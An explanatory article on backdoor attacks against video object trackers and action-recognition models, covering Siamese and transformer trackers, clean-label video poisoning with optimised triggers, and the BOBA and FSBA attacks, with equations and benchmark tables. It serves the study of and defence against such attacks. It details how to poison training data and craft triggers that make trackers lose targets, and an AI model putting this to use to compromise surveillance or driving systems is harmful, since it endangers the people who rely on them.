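# Backdoors in visual object tracking and video detection pipelines

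## How video trackers work and what a backdoor in one is

In a backdoor attack on a video tracker, someone plants a hidden behaviour in the tracking model during its training. The model follows objects normally until a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger, appears in the video. Then it loses its target, follows something else or reports the wrong identity. Trackers are used in surveillance, self-driving vehicles and medical imaging. The people who train them often start from datasets and pre-trained networks supplied by others, and an attacker can plant the backdoor in either. Research on backdoors in video models began in 2020 with models that classify clips and extended to trackers in 2022. Almost all of the evidence comes from laboratory attacks on public benchmark videos, so it is only indirect evidence about systems in use.

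### The tracking loop

In single-object tracking, which many papers call visual object tracking (VOT), the tracker is given a bounding box, which is a rectangle around one object in the first frame. It has to output a box around the same object in every later frame. The object can be anything, such as a car, a football, or one sheep in a flock.

Many of the trackers in this literature descend from SiamFC, which Bertinetto, Valmadre and colleagues (2016), in *Fully-Convolutional Siamese Networks for Object Tracking*, introduced. It works through a video like this:

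1. From the first frame it crops the target with a margin of background and resizes the crop to 127 × 127 pixels. This crop is the *template*. A convolutional network turns it into a small grid of features, and the tracker keeps that grid unchanged for the rest of the video.
2. From the next frame it crops a larger area, the *search region*, around the position it last output, and resizes that to 255 × 255 pixels. The same network encodes it.
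3. It slides the template's features over those of the search region and computes a similarity score at each offset, which gives a map of 17 × 17 scores.
4. It takes the highest score as the target's new position, outputs a box there, and goes back to step 2 with the following frame.

Written as a formula, with $z$ for the template, $x$ for the search region and $\varphi$ for the shared network, the score map is

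$$f(z,x) = \varphi(z) \star \varphi(x) + b,$$

where $\star$ is cross-correlation (the sliding comparison of step 3) and $b$ is a constant. One cell of the map corresponds to eight pixels of the search region, so a peak three cells to the right of the centre means a move of 24 pixels to the right within the resized crop. Bertinetto and colleagues enlarge the map to get finer positions. They also add a smooth window that favours the centre, because objects seldom jump far between two frames.

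Training uses pairs of frames from the same video. The training code uses the annotated boxes to label each cell of the score map +1 if it is close to the object's true centre and −1 otherwise. The network learns to give the +1 cells high scores and the −1 cells low ones.

*SiamMask* (2022), a later tracker of the same family, describes the search region as a crop around the last *estimated* position of the target. The tracker receives the true position only in the first frame, and after that it relies on its own previous estimate.

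SiamFC can only estimate an object's size by trying several scales and keeping the best. Its successors have a *classification branch*, which scores candidate positions as target or background, and a *regression branch*, which predicts the box's location and dimensions. *SiamFC++* (2019) turned SiamFC into a newer tracker one change at a time and found that the regression branch brought the largest gain, ahead of more varied training data and a stronger network.

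### Siamese and one-stream trackers

A *Siamese tracker* encodes the template and the search region with one shared network and then compares the resulting features. It encodes each crop separately, so the template's features do not depend on the contents of the search region.

Ye, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Feature Learning and Relation Modeling for Tracking*, removed that separation. Their tracker, OSTrack, cuts both crops into small square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and joins the two lists into one. With a template of 128 × 128 pixels, a search region of 256 × 256 and the common patch side of 16 pixels, the list holds 64 template patches and 256 search patches. A vision transformer processes the whole list. In each of its self-attention layers, every patch takes in a weighted mixture of information from all the others. For the patches of the search region that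 mixture is

$$W_{xz}V_z + W_{xx}V_x,$$

where $V_z$ and $V_x$ hold the contents of the template and search patches and the $W$ terms are similarity weights. The left-hand term compares the search region with the template, and the right-hand one relates parts of the search region to each other. Feature extraction and matching therefore happen in the same operation, which is why this design goes by the name of *one-stream transformer tracker*.

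At three points in the network, OSTrack also discards the 30 per cent of remaining search patches that least resemble the centre of the template. This leaves about a third of the original patches (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). OSTrack uses them to produce a score map, a small correction to the position, and the width and height of the box.

An attack built for one of these two designs may not work on the other. A sticker that appears in frame 50 cannot alter the template features of a SiamFC-type tracker, because the tracker computes them from frame 1. OSTrack processes the template again with every new frame and mixes in information from the search region, so a patch on the target can change the features of both. In *BadTrack* (2023), Huang, Yu and colleagues object that the first published attack on trackers may not carry over to other designs because it relies on features from a Siamese network.

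### Multi-object tracking, re-identification and video classification

A *multi-object tracker* follows every object of certain classes, such as pedestrians, and starts without a template. It runs an object detector on each frame, then decides which detections belong to which existing tracks. This step, called *association*, uses position, appearance or both. The tracker also follows rules for opening a track for a new object, keeping a track alive for a while when its object goes missing, and eventually closing it. The output is a set of boxes with identity numbers, and an attacker can target either the boxes or the numbers.

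When association uses appearance, it usually relies on *re-identification* (re-ID). A network maps a crop of a person or vehicle to a vector, the *re-ID embedding*, so that two crops of the same individual get nearby vectors. Re-ID can also find one person across several cameras without a tracker. The system compares the embedding of a query image with those of stored images and ranks the stored images by distance.

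*Video classification* assigns one label to a whole clip, typically an action such as swimming. A video classifier outputs no boxes and does not use its answer for one clip to choose the next clip. It is the closest model in this field to an ordinary image classifier, but its input spans multiple frames, and a trigger can too.

### Backdoors, triggers and poisoned data

The basic recipe comes from BadNets, an attack on image classifiers by Tianyu Gu and colleagues. As Li, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Backdoor Attacks on Visual Object Tracking*, set it out, the attacker picks a small share of the training images and stamps a pattern $t$ onto each image $x$:

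$$G(x;t) = (1-\lambda)\otimes x + \lambda\otimes t.$$

Here $\lambda$ is a mask that is 1 where the pattern goes and 0 elsewhere, and $\otimes$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The attacker changes the labels of the stamped images to a class of their choice. During ordinary training, the network learns its normal task from the untouched images and learns from the stamped ones to associate the pattern with that class.

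The *backdoor* is the resulting hidden behaviour, and the *trigger* is the pattern, physical object or change over time that activates it. The *poisoning rate* is the share of training samples that the attacker has altered. Li and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both use 10 per cent in their main tracking experiments, with a small black-and-white patch as the trigger. The number of video frames that must carry the trigger to make the trained tracker fail is a separate quantity.

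A backdoor attacker alters the model before it goes into use, and can then trigger the backdoor in any video with the same printed patch. In an adversarial attack, the better-known way to fool a vision model, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and typically runs an optimisation to find a disturbance that works on a given input.

In a *dirty-label* attack, the poisoned examples have false annotations, while in a *clean-label* attack their annotations are correct. The annotation is a class name for an image classifier and a box for a single-object tracker. A dirty-label attacker therefore moves the tracker's box away from the object, while a clean-label attacker edits only the image. Huang and colleagues expect clean-label poisoning to survive a manual check of a tracking dataset, because the person checking will probably look at the boxes first.

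An attack is *untargeted* if it only makes the tracker fail, and *targeted* if it makes the tracker do something specific that the attacker chose, such as following a decoy or moving its box along a planned path. Most backdoors in image classifiers are targeted, since the attacker has to choose the class that the model will report. Li and colleagues argue that losing the object is the greater threat in tracking, and their attack is untargeted.

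### Two different attackers

Papers on this subject assume one of two attackers, and their results are hard to compare unless the reader keeps track of which.

In a *training-controlled attack*, the attacker runs the training, or can alter it, and hands over a finished model. Li and colleagues consider a company that outsources training to a third-party platform, or a developer who downloads a pre-trained tracker from an untrusted repository. This attacker can write a new loss function and compute it on the network's internal features. The victim never sees the training data, so it hardly matters whether the trigger looks suspicious there, but the model must score well on normal video or nobody will adopt it.

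In a *poison-only attack*, the attacker supplies only data. In the version that Huang and colleagues study, the attacker can change the training videos and their annotations but does not know the architecture, the loss function or the training algorithm. The victim trains the model with standard code. This is a much weaker position for the attacker, and it limits the attack in a way specific to tracking. The victim's code creates the +1 and −1 labels only when it crops the frames, so the attacker can influence them only indirectly, by choosing where to place the trigger and the box in the picture.

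The attacker's success by poisoning data is the more worrying of the two results, because public video datasets have many users and the attacker needs no access to those users' systems. Still, 10 per cent of a training set is a lot to control. An experiment that lets the attacker edit any tenth of the data shows that the mechanism works, but not how easily an outsider could get that much altered video into a real dataset.

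### Why a tracker is a different target from a classifier

BadNets labels the stamped training images with a class the attacker chooses, so it can't be applied directly to a single-object tracker, which has no classes. Bertinetto and colleagues ignore object classes when they train SiamFC. The benchmark *GOT-10k* (2018) has no object classes in common between its training and test videos except persons, so a tracker that does well on it has learned to match appearances, whatever the object. The attacker's trigger therefore has to work on objects that appear nowhere in the training data.

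A tracker's output also has several parts, whereas a classifier gives a single answer, which is all the attacker needs to change. In a modern tracker, the classification branch locates the target, the regression branch sets the box, and a window that favours the centre of the search region then adjusts the scores. A trigger that disrupts one of these may leave the others good enough to keep the target. The attacker also has more ways to do damage, such as leaving the box in the right place but shrinking it to a fraction of the object.

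The largest difference between a tracker and an image classifier is that a tracker's mistake on one frame can affect the next, because the tracker crops its next search region around the box it just predicted. In SiamFC, for a square object with side $a$, the template covers a square of side $2a$ and the search region covers one of side about $4a$, centred on the last predicted position. An error of more than about $2a$ horizontally or vertically, or 100 pixels for an object 50 pixels wide, therefore puts the object's centre outside the next search region. The network can then fail even if it is working correctly, because the target is not in the image it receives.

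Wu, Lim and Yang ran 31 trackers of the time on 100 annotated sequences for *Object Tracking Benchmark* (2015), and observed that a tracker that has failed is unlikely to recover without outside help, such as a detector that finds the object again. It may also recover by luck, if the object moves back to where the box is. A trigger that appears only briefly can therefore, in principle, ruin a long stretch of video. However, the window that penalises large jumps makes it harder for one bad frame to move the box far enough to lose the object.

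### How to measure tracking, and an attack on it

The usual measure for a single frame is the overlap of the predicted box $P$ with the true box $T$, or *intersection over union* (IoU):

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|P \cap T|}{|P \cup T|}.$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap.

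*Average overlap* is the mean IoU over all frames. The *success rate* at a threshold, often 0.5, is the share of frames whose IoU exceeds it. Plotting the success rate against thresholds from 0 to 1 gives a falling curve, which the *area under the curve* (AUC) summarises in one number. Wu, Lim and Yang preferred this area for ranking trackers in *Online Object Tracking* (2013) because any single threshold is arbitrary. *Precision* is the share of frames in which the centre of the predicted box lies within 20 pixels of the true centre.

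As an example, take a target whose true box is 36 pixels wide and 50 high, and five frames after the first.

| Frame | Predicted box | Centre error | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | exact | 0 px | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 px too far right | 4 px | 0.80 |
| 3 | 9 px too far right | 9 px | 0.60 |
| 4 | right centre, half the width and height | 0 px | 0.25 |
| 5 | elsewhere in the picture | 150 px | 0.00 |

In frame 3 the boxes share 27 × 50 = 1,350 pixels and together cover 2,250, so their overlap is 0.60. Average overlap across the five frames is (1.00 + 0.80 + 0.60 + 0.25 + 0.00) / 5 = 0.53. The success rate at a threshold of 0.5 is 3 out of 5, or 0.6. Precision is 4 out of 5, or 0.8, since frame 4 counts as a hit even though the box misses three quarters of the object. For the AUC, four frames exceed every threshold below 0.25, three exceed those from there to 0.6, two those up to 0.8 and one those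 up to 1. The area is therefore 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.35 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.53, the same as the average overlap. Wu and colleagues show in their 2015 paper that the two match when the thresholds are numerous and evenly spaced. Papers usually report these scores as percentages.

These averages depend on when the failure happens. If a trigger makes a tracker permanently lose its target in frame 10 of a 1,000-frame video, the tracker scores close to zero, but if the same trigger does this in frame 900, the score barely drops. Some benchmarks avoid this problem by restarting the tracker after each loss. However, Huang and colleagues point out that the accuracy score of one such benchmark, VOT2018, covers only successfully tracked frames, so it can stay high even when the tracker keeps losing its target.

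A backdoored model should perform well on clean video, ideally as well as a benign model (one trained without poison), and badly on video with the trigger, so evaluating an attack requires a score for each. In Li and colleagues' definition, the expected tracking loss on clean video must not exceed $\beta$, and the expected loss on triggered video must exceed the clean-video loss by at least $\alpha$.

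Read literally, that definition could also fit a model without a backdoor, because any tracker may do worse when a patch covers part of the object. To check for this, both groups also run the benign model on the triggered video. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the AUC of a benign SiamFC++ tracker fell from 64.13 to 59.79 per cent on OTB100, a set of 100 test sequences, when the trigger appeared only in the first frame. Huang and colleagues put the trigger on the target in every frame after the first. On LaSOT, a benchmark of long videos, their benign SiamRPN++, another Siamese tracker, scored 47.88 on clean video, 46.31 with a plain white patch, 44.83 with a chessboard and 42.96 with a patch of random colours. The benign OSTrack lost less than one point with the chessboard.

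A fair estimate of the backdoor's effect subtracts this loss. If a backdoored tracker drops from 60 to 20 and its benign counterpart from 62 to 58, the backdoor accounts for about 36 of the 40 points. The correction is small for small patches and grows with patch size. When Huang and colleagues fixed the trigger's side at 20 pixels regardless of object size, the benign tracker's scores also fell sharply, because the patch hid most of the smaller targets. For their main experiments, they set the side to 15 per cent of the square root of the box's area, which is 12 pixels for a 100 × 64 box.

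## 2020: the first backdoors in video models

Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, planted a backdoor in models that recognise human actions in video clips. Their attack is poison-only and clean-label. The attacker edits some training videos of one class, the *target class*, and leaves their labels correct. A model trained on those videos assigns clips from other classes to the target class whenever they carry the trigger. Zhao and colleagues first tried an existing attack designed for image classifiers, which succeeded in about 1% of attempts on their hardest video dataset.

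Their work was the first on backdoors in video models with many classes, though they describe it as the first on video backdoors overall. Bhalerao, Kallas and colleagues (2019) had already attacked a video model with two classes in *Luminance-based video backdoor attack against anti-spoofing rebroadcast detection*. That model distinguishes a live face from a recording that an impostor holds up to the camera. The trigger was a faint, regular rise and fall in the brightness of the whole picture. When Bhalerao and colleagues falsified the labels, poisoning 3 per cent of the data was enough. With correct labels, they had to poison at least 20 per cent to see any effect beyond the benign model's own errors, and the attack's success rate passed 50 per cent only when they poisoned half the data.

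### Why correct labels get in the attacker's way

In BadNets, the false label forces the network to learn the trigger. If a photograph of a dog is stamped with a patch and labelled "bird", only the patch predicts the label. A clean-label attacker can stamp only photographs of real birds. The network can already recognise these by their wings and beaks, so it can predict the label without learning the patch.

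Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, measured this on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes. They stamped the trigger on a quarter of the images in the target class and repeated the test with each class as the target. The attack success rate is the share of test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class once they carry the trigger. It exceeded 50 per cent for only one of the ten classes.

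They solved this by making the stamped images harder for a model to recognise. Before adding the patch, they changed the pixels slightly so that a separately trained classifier would get the image wrong, while a person would still see a bird. With 75 such images, or 1.5 per cent of the class, the attack succeeded more than 50 per cent of the time on half the classes. The model kept misclassifying these training images when Turner and colleagues removed the patch, which is good evidence that it had learned to rely on the patch. When they altered every image in the target class, however, the model could no longer recognise that class without the patch, and an ordinary accuracy test would expose such a model.

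### The four conditions

Zhao and colleagues carried this attack over to video by perturbing the clips and adding a fixed patch to their frames. From the results they named four conditions under which image backdoors are likely to fail:

- The input has more dimensions. A clip of 64 colour frames at 224 × 224 pixels holds about 9.6 million numbers, against 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image, so the network has much more material besides the trigger to learn from.
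- The resolution is high, for example 224 × 224 instead of 32 × 32. Natural features are then easier to make out. *Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers* (2022) also reports that earlier clean-label attacks fail on high-resolution images.
- The dataset is "sparse", with many classes and few examples of each. A clean-label attacker can use only examples of the target class, and a small class supplies few of them.
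- The labels are correct, so nothing forces the network to connect the trigger with the target class. Its convolutional layers may discard the patch as irrelevant.

To test the conditions, they ran the image attack on five datasets, always with correct labels. Each time, they poisoned 30 per cent of the target class with a patch covering 1 per cent of the picture, a square about 22 pixels a side at the higher resolution and about 3 at the lower. VOC2012-10 (photographs) and UCF-10 (action videos) each consist of ten classes drawn at random from a larger dataset.

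| Dataset | Difficulties besides correct labels | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | 78.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | sparse | 43.7% |
| VOC2012-10 | high resolution | 25.2% |
| UCF-10 | video | 47.2% |
| UCF-101 | high resolution, video, sparse | 1.1% |

The first two rows are the clearest comparison because they use the same network and photographs of the same size. The success rate fell from 78.2 per cent with 10 classes to 43.7 per cent with 100. Some of that drop may come from the smaller share of poisoned data in the training set. If classes are about equal in size, 30 per cent of one class is 3 per cent of a ten-class dataset but about 0.3 per cent of one with 100 or 101 classes. The fall from 47.2 per cent on UCF-10 to 1.1 per cent on UCF-101 is larger, but the resolution rose as well as the number of classes, and either change may be responsible.

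The evidence that video is inherently harder to attack is weaker. The attack did worse on UCF-10 videos than on CIFAR-10 photographs, although both datasets have ten classes and neither has high resolution. But the tests also used different networks and unrelated subject matter, so the video format may not have caused the drop.

Every row in the table has correct labels, so the table cannot show how much that condition matters. *Look, Listen, and Attack* (Hammoud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) disputes the general conclusion that image backdoors work poorly on video. It reports tests of five image attacks that used falsified labels instead, on UCF-101 and against the same type of network, I3D. All five succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time, whether the trigger stayed the same in every frame or varied between frames. Accuracy on clean clips was between 93.95 and 94.29 per cent, compared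 with 93.95 per cent for a model without a backdoor.

However, Hammoud and colleagues poisoned 10 per cent of the whole training set, more than thirty times the share in the UCF-101 test above, and assumed an attacker who also trains the model, so the two sets of results are compatible. Image triggers can work very well on video when the attacker has plenty of poisoned data and can falsify the labels, but a clean-label attacker restricted to one small class needs something stronger.

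### How the attack works

Zhao and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the victim's network architecture and can see the training data, but knows nothing else about the training. Huang and colleagues later give their poison-only attacker less information. Zhao's attacker first trains a benign model with the victim's architecture, then uses it to prepare the poison in three steps.

**Optimising the trigger.** A chessboard or a white square means nothing to a network until training gives it a meaning. Zhao and colleagues instead search for a patch that the benign model already takes as evidence for the target class. They call it a *universal adversarial trigger*: adversarial because they find it by optimising against a model, and universal because one pattern has to work on all videos. The objective is

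$$\min_t \sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(-\frac{1}{l}\sum_{j=1}^{l} y_j \log h_j(\tilde{x}_i)\right), \qquad \tilde{x}_i = (1-m)*x_i + m*t.$$

Here $x_i$ is one of the $M$ training videos that do not belong to the target class, and $t$ is the trigger pattern. The mask $m$ is 1 in a small area at the bottom right and 0 elsewhere, so $\tilde{x}_i$ is the video with the trigger pasted in. The number of classes is $l$, and $h_j(\tilde{x}_i)$ is the benign model's probability for class $j$. The label $y_j$ is 1 for the target class and 0 for all others.

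Only one $y_j$ is nonzero, so the inner sum reduces to the logarithm of the target class's probability. The negative logarithm is about 4.6 when that probability is 0.01 and about 0.1 when it is 0.9. Minimising the sum therefore means finding the single patch that makes the model assign the highest probability to the target class across all these videos.

The search starts from random pixels. At each step the attacker picks a small batch of videos from other classes, pastes in the current patch and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the patch's pixels. Then

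$$t \leftarrow t - \alpha\,\text{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial t}\right),$$

where $L$ is the loss on that batch and $\alpha$ is the step size. Every pixel value of the patch moves by the same small amount, up or down, in whichever direction reduces the loss. The attacker carries the updated patch over to the next batch, so it cannot settle on something that works for only a few videos.

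**Weakening the videos' own features.** The attacker now takes some videos of the target class and adds a faint perturbation $\eta$ to each, as Turner and colleagues did with images:

$$\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty < \epsilon} L(x+\eta).$$

The condition under the maximum means that every pixel value must change by less than $\epsilon$, which keeps the video looking normal. The method, projected gradient descent, takes small steps that increase $L$ and brings the result back within the limit after each step.

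Zhao and colleagues tried two versions of $L$. The first is largest when the benign model spreads its probability evenly over all classes, so raising it leaves the video with no strong features of any class. The second, which they call *targeted*, is the model's ordinary classification loss for the video's true class. Raising it tends to make the model confident that the video shows some other action. In both cases the label still looks correct to a human viewer, but the network can't easily predict it from the video's own content.

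The attacker pastes the optimised trigger into the frames of these perturbed videos and releases them, correctly labelled, among the clean data. The victim then trains as usual. To activate the backdoor, the attacker pastes the same trigger into the frames of a test clip, which does not need to be perturbed.

### Results on video

On UCF-101 the new attack succeeded 82.2 per cent of the time, against 1.1 per cent for the image attack. To match the image attack as closely as possible, Zhao and colleagues kept the same patch size and share of poisoned videos, and used the targeted perturbation. The improvement therefore comes mainly from replacing an arbitrary patch with an optimised one.

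Zhao and colleagues tested their attack on two datasets, UCF-101 and HMDB-51, which has 51 classes, and on two kinds of model, I3D and CNN+LSTM. I3D's filters span time as well as the image, so it processes motion and appearance together. CNN+LSTM extracts features from each frame with an image network and feeds them in order to a recurrent network. When trained without poisoned data, I3D correctly classified 91.5 per cent of the test clips in UCF-101 and 63.4 per cent of those in HMDB-51, while CNN+LSTM correctly classified 76.6 per cent and 45.3 per cent. Zhao and colleagues report that their attack was far more effective than the existing one across these datasets and models, and that the same kind of trigger also strengthened backdoors in image classifiers.

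The backdoor may not account for all of the 82.2 per cent. The attacker optimises the trigger patch to mislead a benign model, so the patch may cause some errors even in a model that never saw a poisoned video. As with trackers, isolating the backdoor's effect requires subtracting the patch's effect on a benign model. Bhalerao and colleagues had the same problem with their brightness trigger, which also fooled their benign model when they made it strong enough.

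### Attempts at detection

Zhao and colleagues discuss three defences from work on images. The simplest is to flip and crop training examples at random, which may move the trigger or cut it off. On CIFAR-10, Turner and colleagues found that this made a trigger in one corner almost useless. When they copied the trigger into all four corners, the random flips and crops helped the attack instead.

A second defence, *spectral signatures*, looks for poisoned examples in the training set. The defender records the network's internal features for all examples of a class, uses singular value decomposition to find outliers, then removes them and retrains the model. *Neural Cleanse* inspects the finished model instead. For each class, it searches for a small change that would make the model assign other inputs to that class. If one class needs a much smaller change than the others, the defender suspects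 a backdoor.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that their attack is resistant to existing detection methods, but elsewhere in the paper they write more cautiously that these methods cannot completely avoid it. Under the more cautious claim, a defence might still remove some of the poisoned data or lower the attack's success rate, which would help a victim.

### What remained untested

Zhao and colleagues put the trigger on every frame, so they did not show how few frames would have been enough. Hammoud and colleagues point out that video classifiers commonly sample short clips from a video and crop the frames in several ways. A trigger in a single frame might never reach the model, and one in the corner might be cropped out. Zhao and colleagues took their assumptions about the attacker from work on images, where there are no frames to sample. They also treated the trigger as a patch in the picture,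 whereas later attacks, such as the one in *Temporal-Distributed Backdoor Attack against Video Based Action Recognition*, spread it over time.

All the trials were digital, with the patch pasted into the video file. A printed patch filmed by a camera would look different depending on distance, angle, lighting and compression, and a pattern optimised pixel by pixel might not work after those changes. Bhalerao and colleagues had chosen a brightness trigger partly because it should still work when filmed from a screen, but they also only simulated the filming, using software to rotate, resize and shear the video and change its contrast.

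The models also gave one label per clip rather than a position, so the trials could not show how an error carries over from one frame to the next. The method itself depends on classes, since it optimises class probabilities to produce both the trigger and the perturbation. An attacker targeting a single-object tracker would instead need an objective that acts on the similarity scores or the predicted box.

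## 2022: a single-object tracker made to lose its target

In 2022 Li and colleagues presented the first backdoor attack on a tracker, the few-shot backdoor attack (FSBA). It is training-controlled and untargeted. They tested it on the Siamese trackers SiamFC, SiamRPN++ and SiamFC++.

The researchers first tried a more obvious method, falsifying the labels that the training code assigns to positions in the picture. It worked on SiamFC, the oldest of the three trackers, but had almost no effect on SiamFC++. FSBA instead leaves the labels unchanged and alters the features that the network computes from a picture containing the trigger.

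### Flipping the labels

An attacker who controls the training code can swap the classification branch's labels, +1 for target and −1 for background, whenever the trigger is present. Li and colleagues call this baseline the branch-oriented backdoor attack (BOBA). It takes a random 10 per cent of the training samples and adds the following loss to the ordinary one:

$$\mathcal{L}_p = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_s|}\sum_{(x,z,b,y)\in\mathcal{D}_s}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(G(x;t),z,b,-y\big)+\mathcal{L}\big(x,G(z;t),b,-y\big)\Big].$$

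Here $\mathcal{D}_s$ is the chosen tenth of the data, $x$ is the search region, $z$ is the template, $b$ is the true box and $y$ is the labels of the candidate positions. $G$ stamps the trigger $t$ onto an image. The trigger is in the search region in the left-hand term and in the template in the right-hand term. In both terms, the minus sign before $y$ reverses the labels, which trains the network to treat the object as background and everything around it as the target.

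The trigger is a black-and-white square in the centre, covering 1 per cent of the search region. With SiamFC's proportions, the search region is about four times as wide as a square object, so the trigger would be 0.4 times as wide as the object and cover about 16 per cent of the object's area.

The table gives AUC (in per cent) on OTB100. "Trigger" means the pattern appears only in the first frame, which supplies the template for the rest of the video.

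| Tracker | Output branches | Benign, clean | Benign, trigger | BOBA, clean | BOBA, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamFC | 1 | 58.93 | 54.06 | 53.78 | 9.51 |
| SiamRPN++ | 2 | 63.18 | 61.64 | 54.85 | 21.02 |
| SiamFC++ | 3 | 64.13 | 59.79 | 60.81 | 57.79 |

BOBA makes SiamFC useless on triggered video. On SiamFC++, however, the trigger lowers the backdoored model's score by 3.02 points and the benign model's by 4.34, so there is no sign of a backdoor in this test. When the trigger appears in the first 10 per cent of the frames, the backdoored model's AUC is 57.04, and its drop is only about one point larger than the benign model's.

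BOBA's result on SiamRPN++ lies in between. The score falls from 54.85 to 21.02, a serious tracking failure, although Li and colleagues group SiamRPN++ with SiamFC++ as trackers on which BOBA is ineffective. BOBA's weakness here is that it also lowers the score on clean video by more than eight points.

### Why the newer trackers resist

SiamFC has only the classification branch. SiamRPN++ adds a regression branch for the box, and SiamFC++ has a further branch for *centerness*, an estimate of how close a position is to the middle of the object. BOBA falsifies only the classification labels. The box $b$ in its loss stays correct, so, as the formula is written, the regression branch still learns to predict the correct box from triggered pictures.

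Li and colleagues measured how much the trigger affects each branch by computing the difference between the branch's loss on triggered frames and on clean frames at the end of training. A difference near zero means that the trigger has little effect on that branch.

| Tracker | Training | Classification | Regression | Centerness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamFC | Benign | 0.0033 | – | – |
| | BOBA | 2.9643 | – | – |
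| | FSBA | 11.7868 | – | – |
| SiamRPN++ | Benign | 0.0036 | 0.0062 | – |
| | BOBA | 0.7939 | 0.0262 | – |
| | FSBA | 2.3086 | 0.0924 | – |
| SiamFC++ | Benign | 0.0195 | 0.0512 | 0.0069 |
| | BOBA | 0.4303 | 0.0306 | 0.0043 |
| | FSBA | 0.7483 | 0.5404 | 0.0754 |

The branches use different loss functions, so the numbers are comparable only within one column and one tracker. In SiamFC++, BOBA raises the classification difference to 22 times the benign value. The regression and centerness differences are smaller than in the benign model, so the trigger affects those two branches slightly less after the attack than without it. FSBA raises both differences to more than ten times the benign value.

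SiamFC++ keeps its target even when the trigger disturbs its classification branch this much, because the tracker depends mainly on which candidate position scores highest. The loss averages over all positions, so it can get much worse while the highest score stays on the object.

Li and colleagues trace the failure further back, to the *backbone*, the network that turns each crop into features for all the branches. They plotted the features of clean and triggered frames in two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep similar items close together. In SiamFC under BOBA, the triggered frames form a separate cluster from the clean ones, but in SiamRPN++ and SiamFC++ each triggered frame lies close to its clean version. As the network learned the flipped labels during training, the distance between clean and triggered features grew in SiamFC and stayed level or shrank in the other two trackers.

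Their explanation is that every additional branch makes it harder for BOBA to separate the features. This is plausible, since a branch that still has to find the correct box in a triggered picture needs features much like the clean ones. But the evidence is a correlation across three trackers that differ in more than their branches. Each has a different backbone, and the standard training code for SiamFC++ freezes the backbone's convolutional layers for the first 10 of 20 epochs (passes through the training data), then releases only some of them. BOBA therefore had less opportunity to change the features of SiamFC++. The distance between features also can't fully explain the damage, because BOBA did considerable damage to SiamRPN++ even though the features of clean and triggered frames were close together.

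### Pushing the features apart

FSBA acts on the backbone directly. For a search region $x$ and a template $z$, Li and colleagues define the *feature loss*

$$\mathcal{L}_f(x,z) = d\big(\varphi(x),\,\varphi(G(x;t))\big) + d\big(\varphi(z),\,\varphi(G(z;t))\big),$$

where $\varphi$ is the backbone and $d$ is the $\ell_1$ distance, the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding values. If a clean crop had the features (0.2, 0.5, 0.1) and its triggered copy had (0.9, 0.1, 0.4), the distance would be 0.7 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.4. Despite the name "loss", the attacker wants this number to be large.

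Training alternates between two kinds of update:

1. The attacker trains the tracker in the usual way on clean pairs of template and search region, with correct labels and boxes, which reduces the ordinary tracking loss.
2. The attacker takes pairs from a random 10 per cent of the training data, makes a triggered copy of each crop, and adjusts the backbone to increase $\mathcal{L}_f$.

The distance between features has no upper limit, so a network trained only to increase it would soon be unable to track anything. The clean updates keep the features of ordinary frames useful, and the other updates then move the features of triggered frames away from those. When they increase the feature loss, Li and colleagues also cut the learning rate to a quarter of its normal value for SiamFC, a tenth for SiamRPN++ and a half for SiamFC++. SiamRPN++ uses features from several layers of its backbone, so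 they average the feature loss over those layers.

The trigger gives the template features unlike those of any object the tracker has learned to match. When the tracker compares them with the features of a clean search region, the similarity scores no longer reliably indicate where the target is. The regression branch uses the same distorted features, so its bounding boxes are also inaccurate.

During SiamFC's training, the feature loss rose from 0.58 after one epoch to 2.85 after 10 and 8.47 by epoch 30. Over the same period, the tracker's precision on OTB100 with the trigger in the first frame fell from 40.32 per cent to 15.55 and then 11.23. Both changed little in the remaining 20 epochs. While the network was learning to fail when the trigger was present, its precision on clean video rose from 63.88 to 76.23 per cent over the whole run.

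### Results on three benchmarks

The test videos differ greatly in length. OTB100 videos have about 100 to 4,000 frames. The GOT-10k validation set has 180 videos of about 100 frames each, and the LaSOT test set has 280 videos that average about 2,500 frames. The table gives the AUC in per cent.

| Test set | Tracker | Benign, clean | FSBA, clean | FSBA, trigger in first frame | FSBA, trigger in first 10% of frames |
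|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTB100 | SiamFC | 58.93 | 57.82 | 10.20 | 6.49 |
| | SiamRPN++ | 63.18 | 55.72 | 12.75 | 6.79 |
| | SiamFC++ | 64.13 | 62.73 | 18.78 | 10.65 |
| GOT-10k | SiamFC | 53.93 | 51.01 | 17.17 | 15.39 |
| | SiamRPN++ | 67.38 | 54.20 | 18.32 | 16.63 |
| | SiamFC++ | 72.17 | 70.54 | 35.82 | 13.32 |
| LaSOT | SiamFC | 33.18 | 31.36 | 10.84 | 8.60 |
| | SiamRPN++ | 48.79 | 38.36 | 7.39 | 5.61 |
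| | SiamFC++ | 51.40 | 49.25 | 16.39 | 5.56 |

The improvement over BOBA is clearest on SiamFC++. On OTB100, a trigger in the first frame lowers the score of FSBA's model from 62.73 to 18.78, a loss of 43.95 points. The benign model loses 4.34 points to the same patch, so the backdoor accounts for about 40 points of the loss. The same calculation gives about 32 points on GOT-10k and 31 on LaSOT.

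On the other two trackers, FSBA's advantage is smaller. BOBA brings SiamFC down to 9.51 on OTB100, slightly below FSBA's 10.20, but SiamFC tracks clean video better under FSBA (57.82 against 53.78). With SiamRPN++ on LaSOT and the trigger in the first 10 per cent of the frames, the two attacks are almost level, at 5.91 for BOBA and 5.61 for FSBA.

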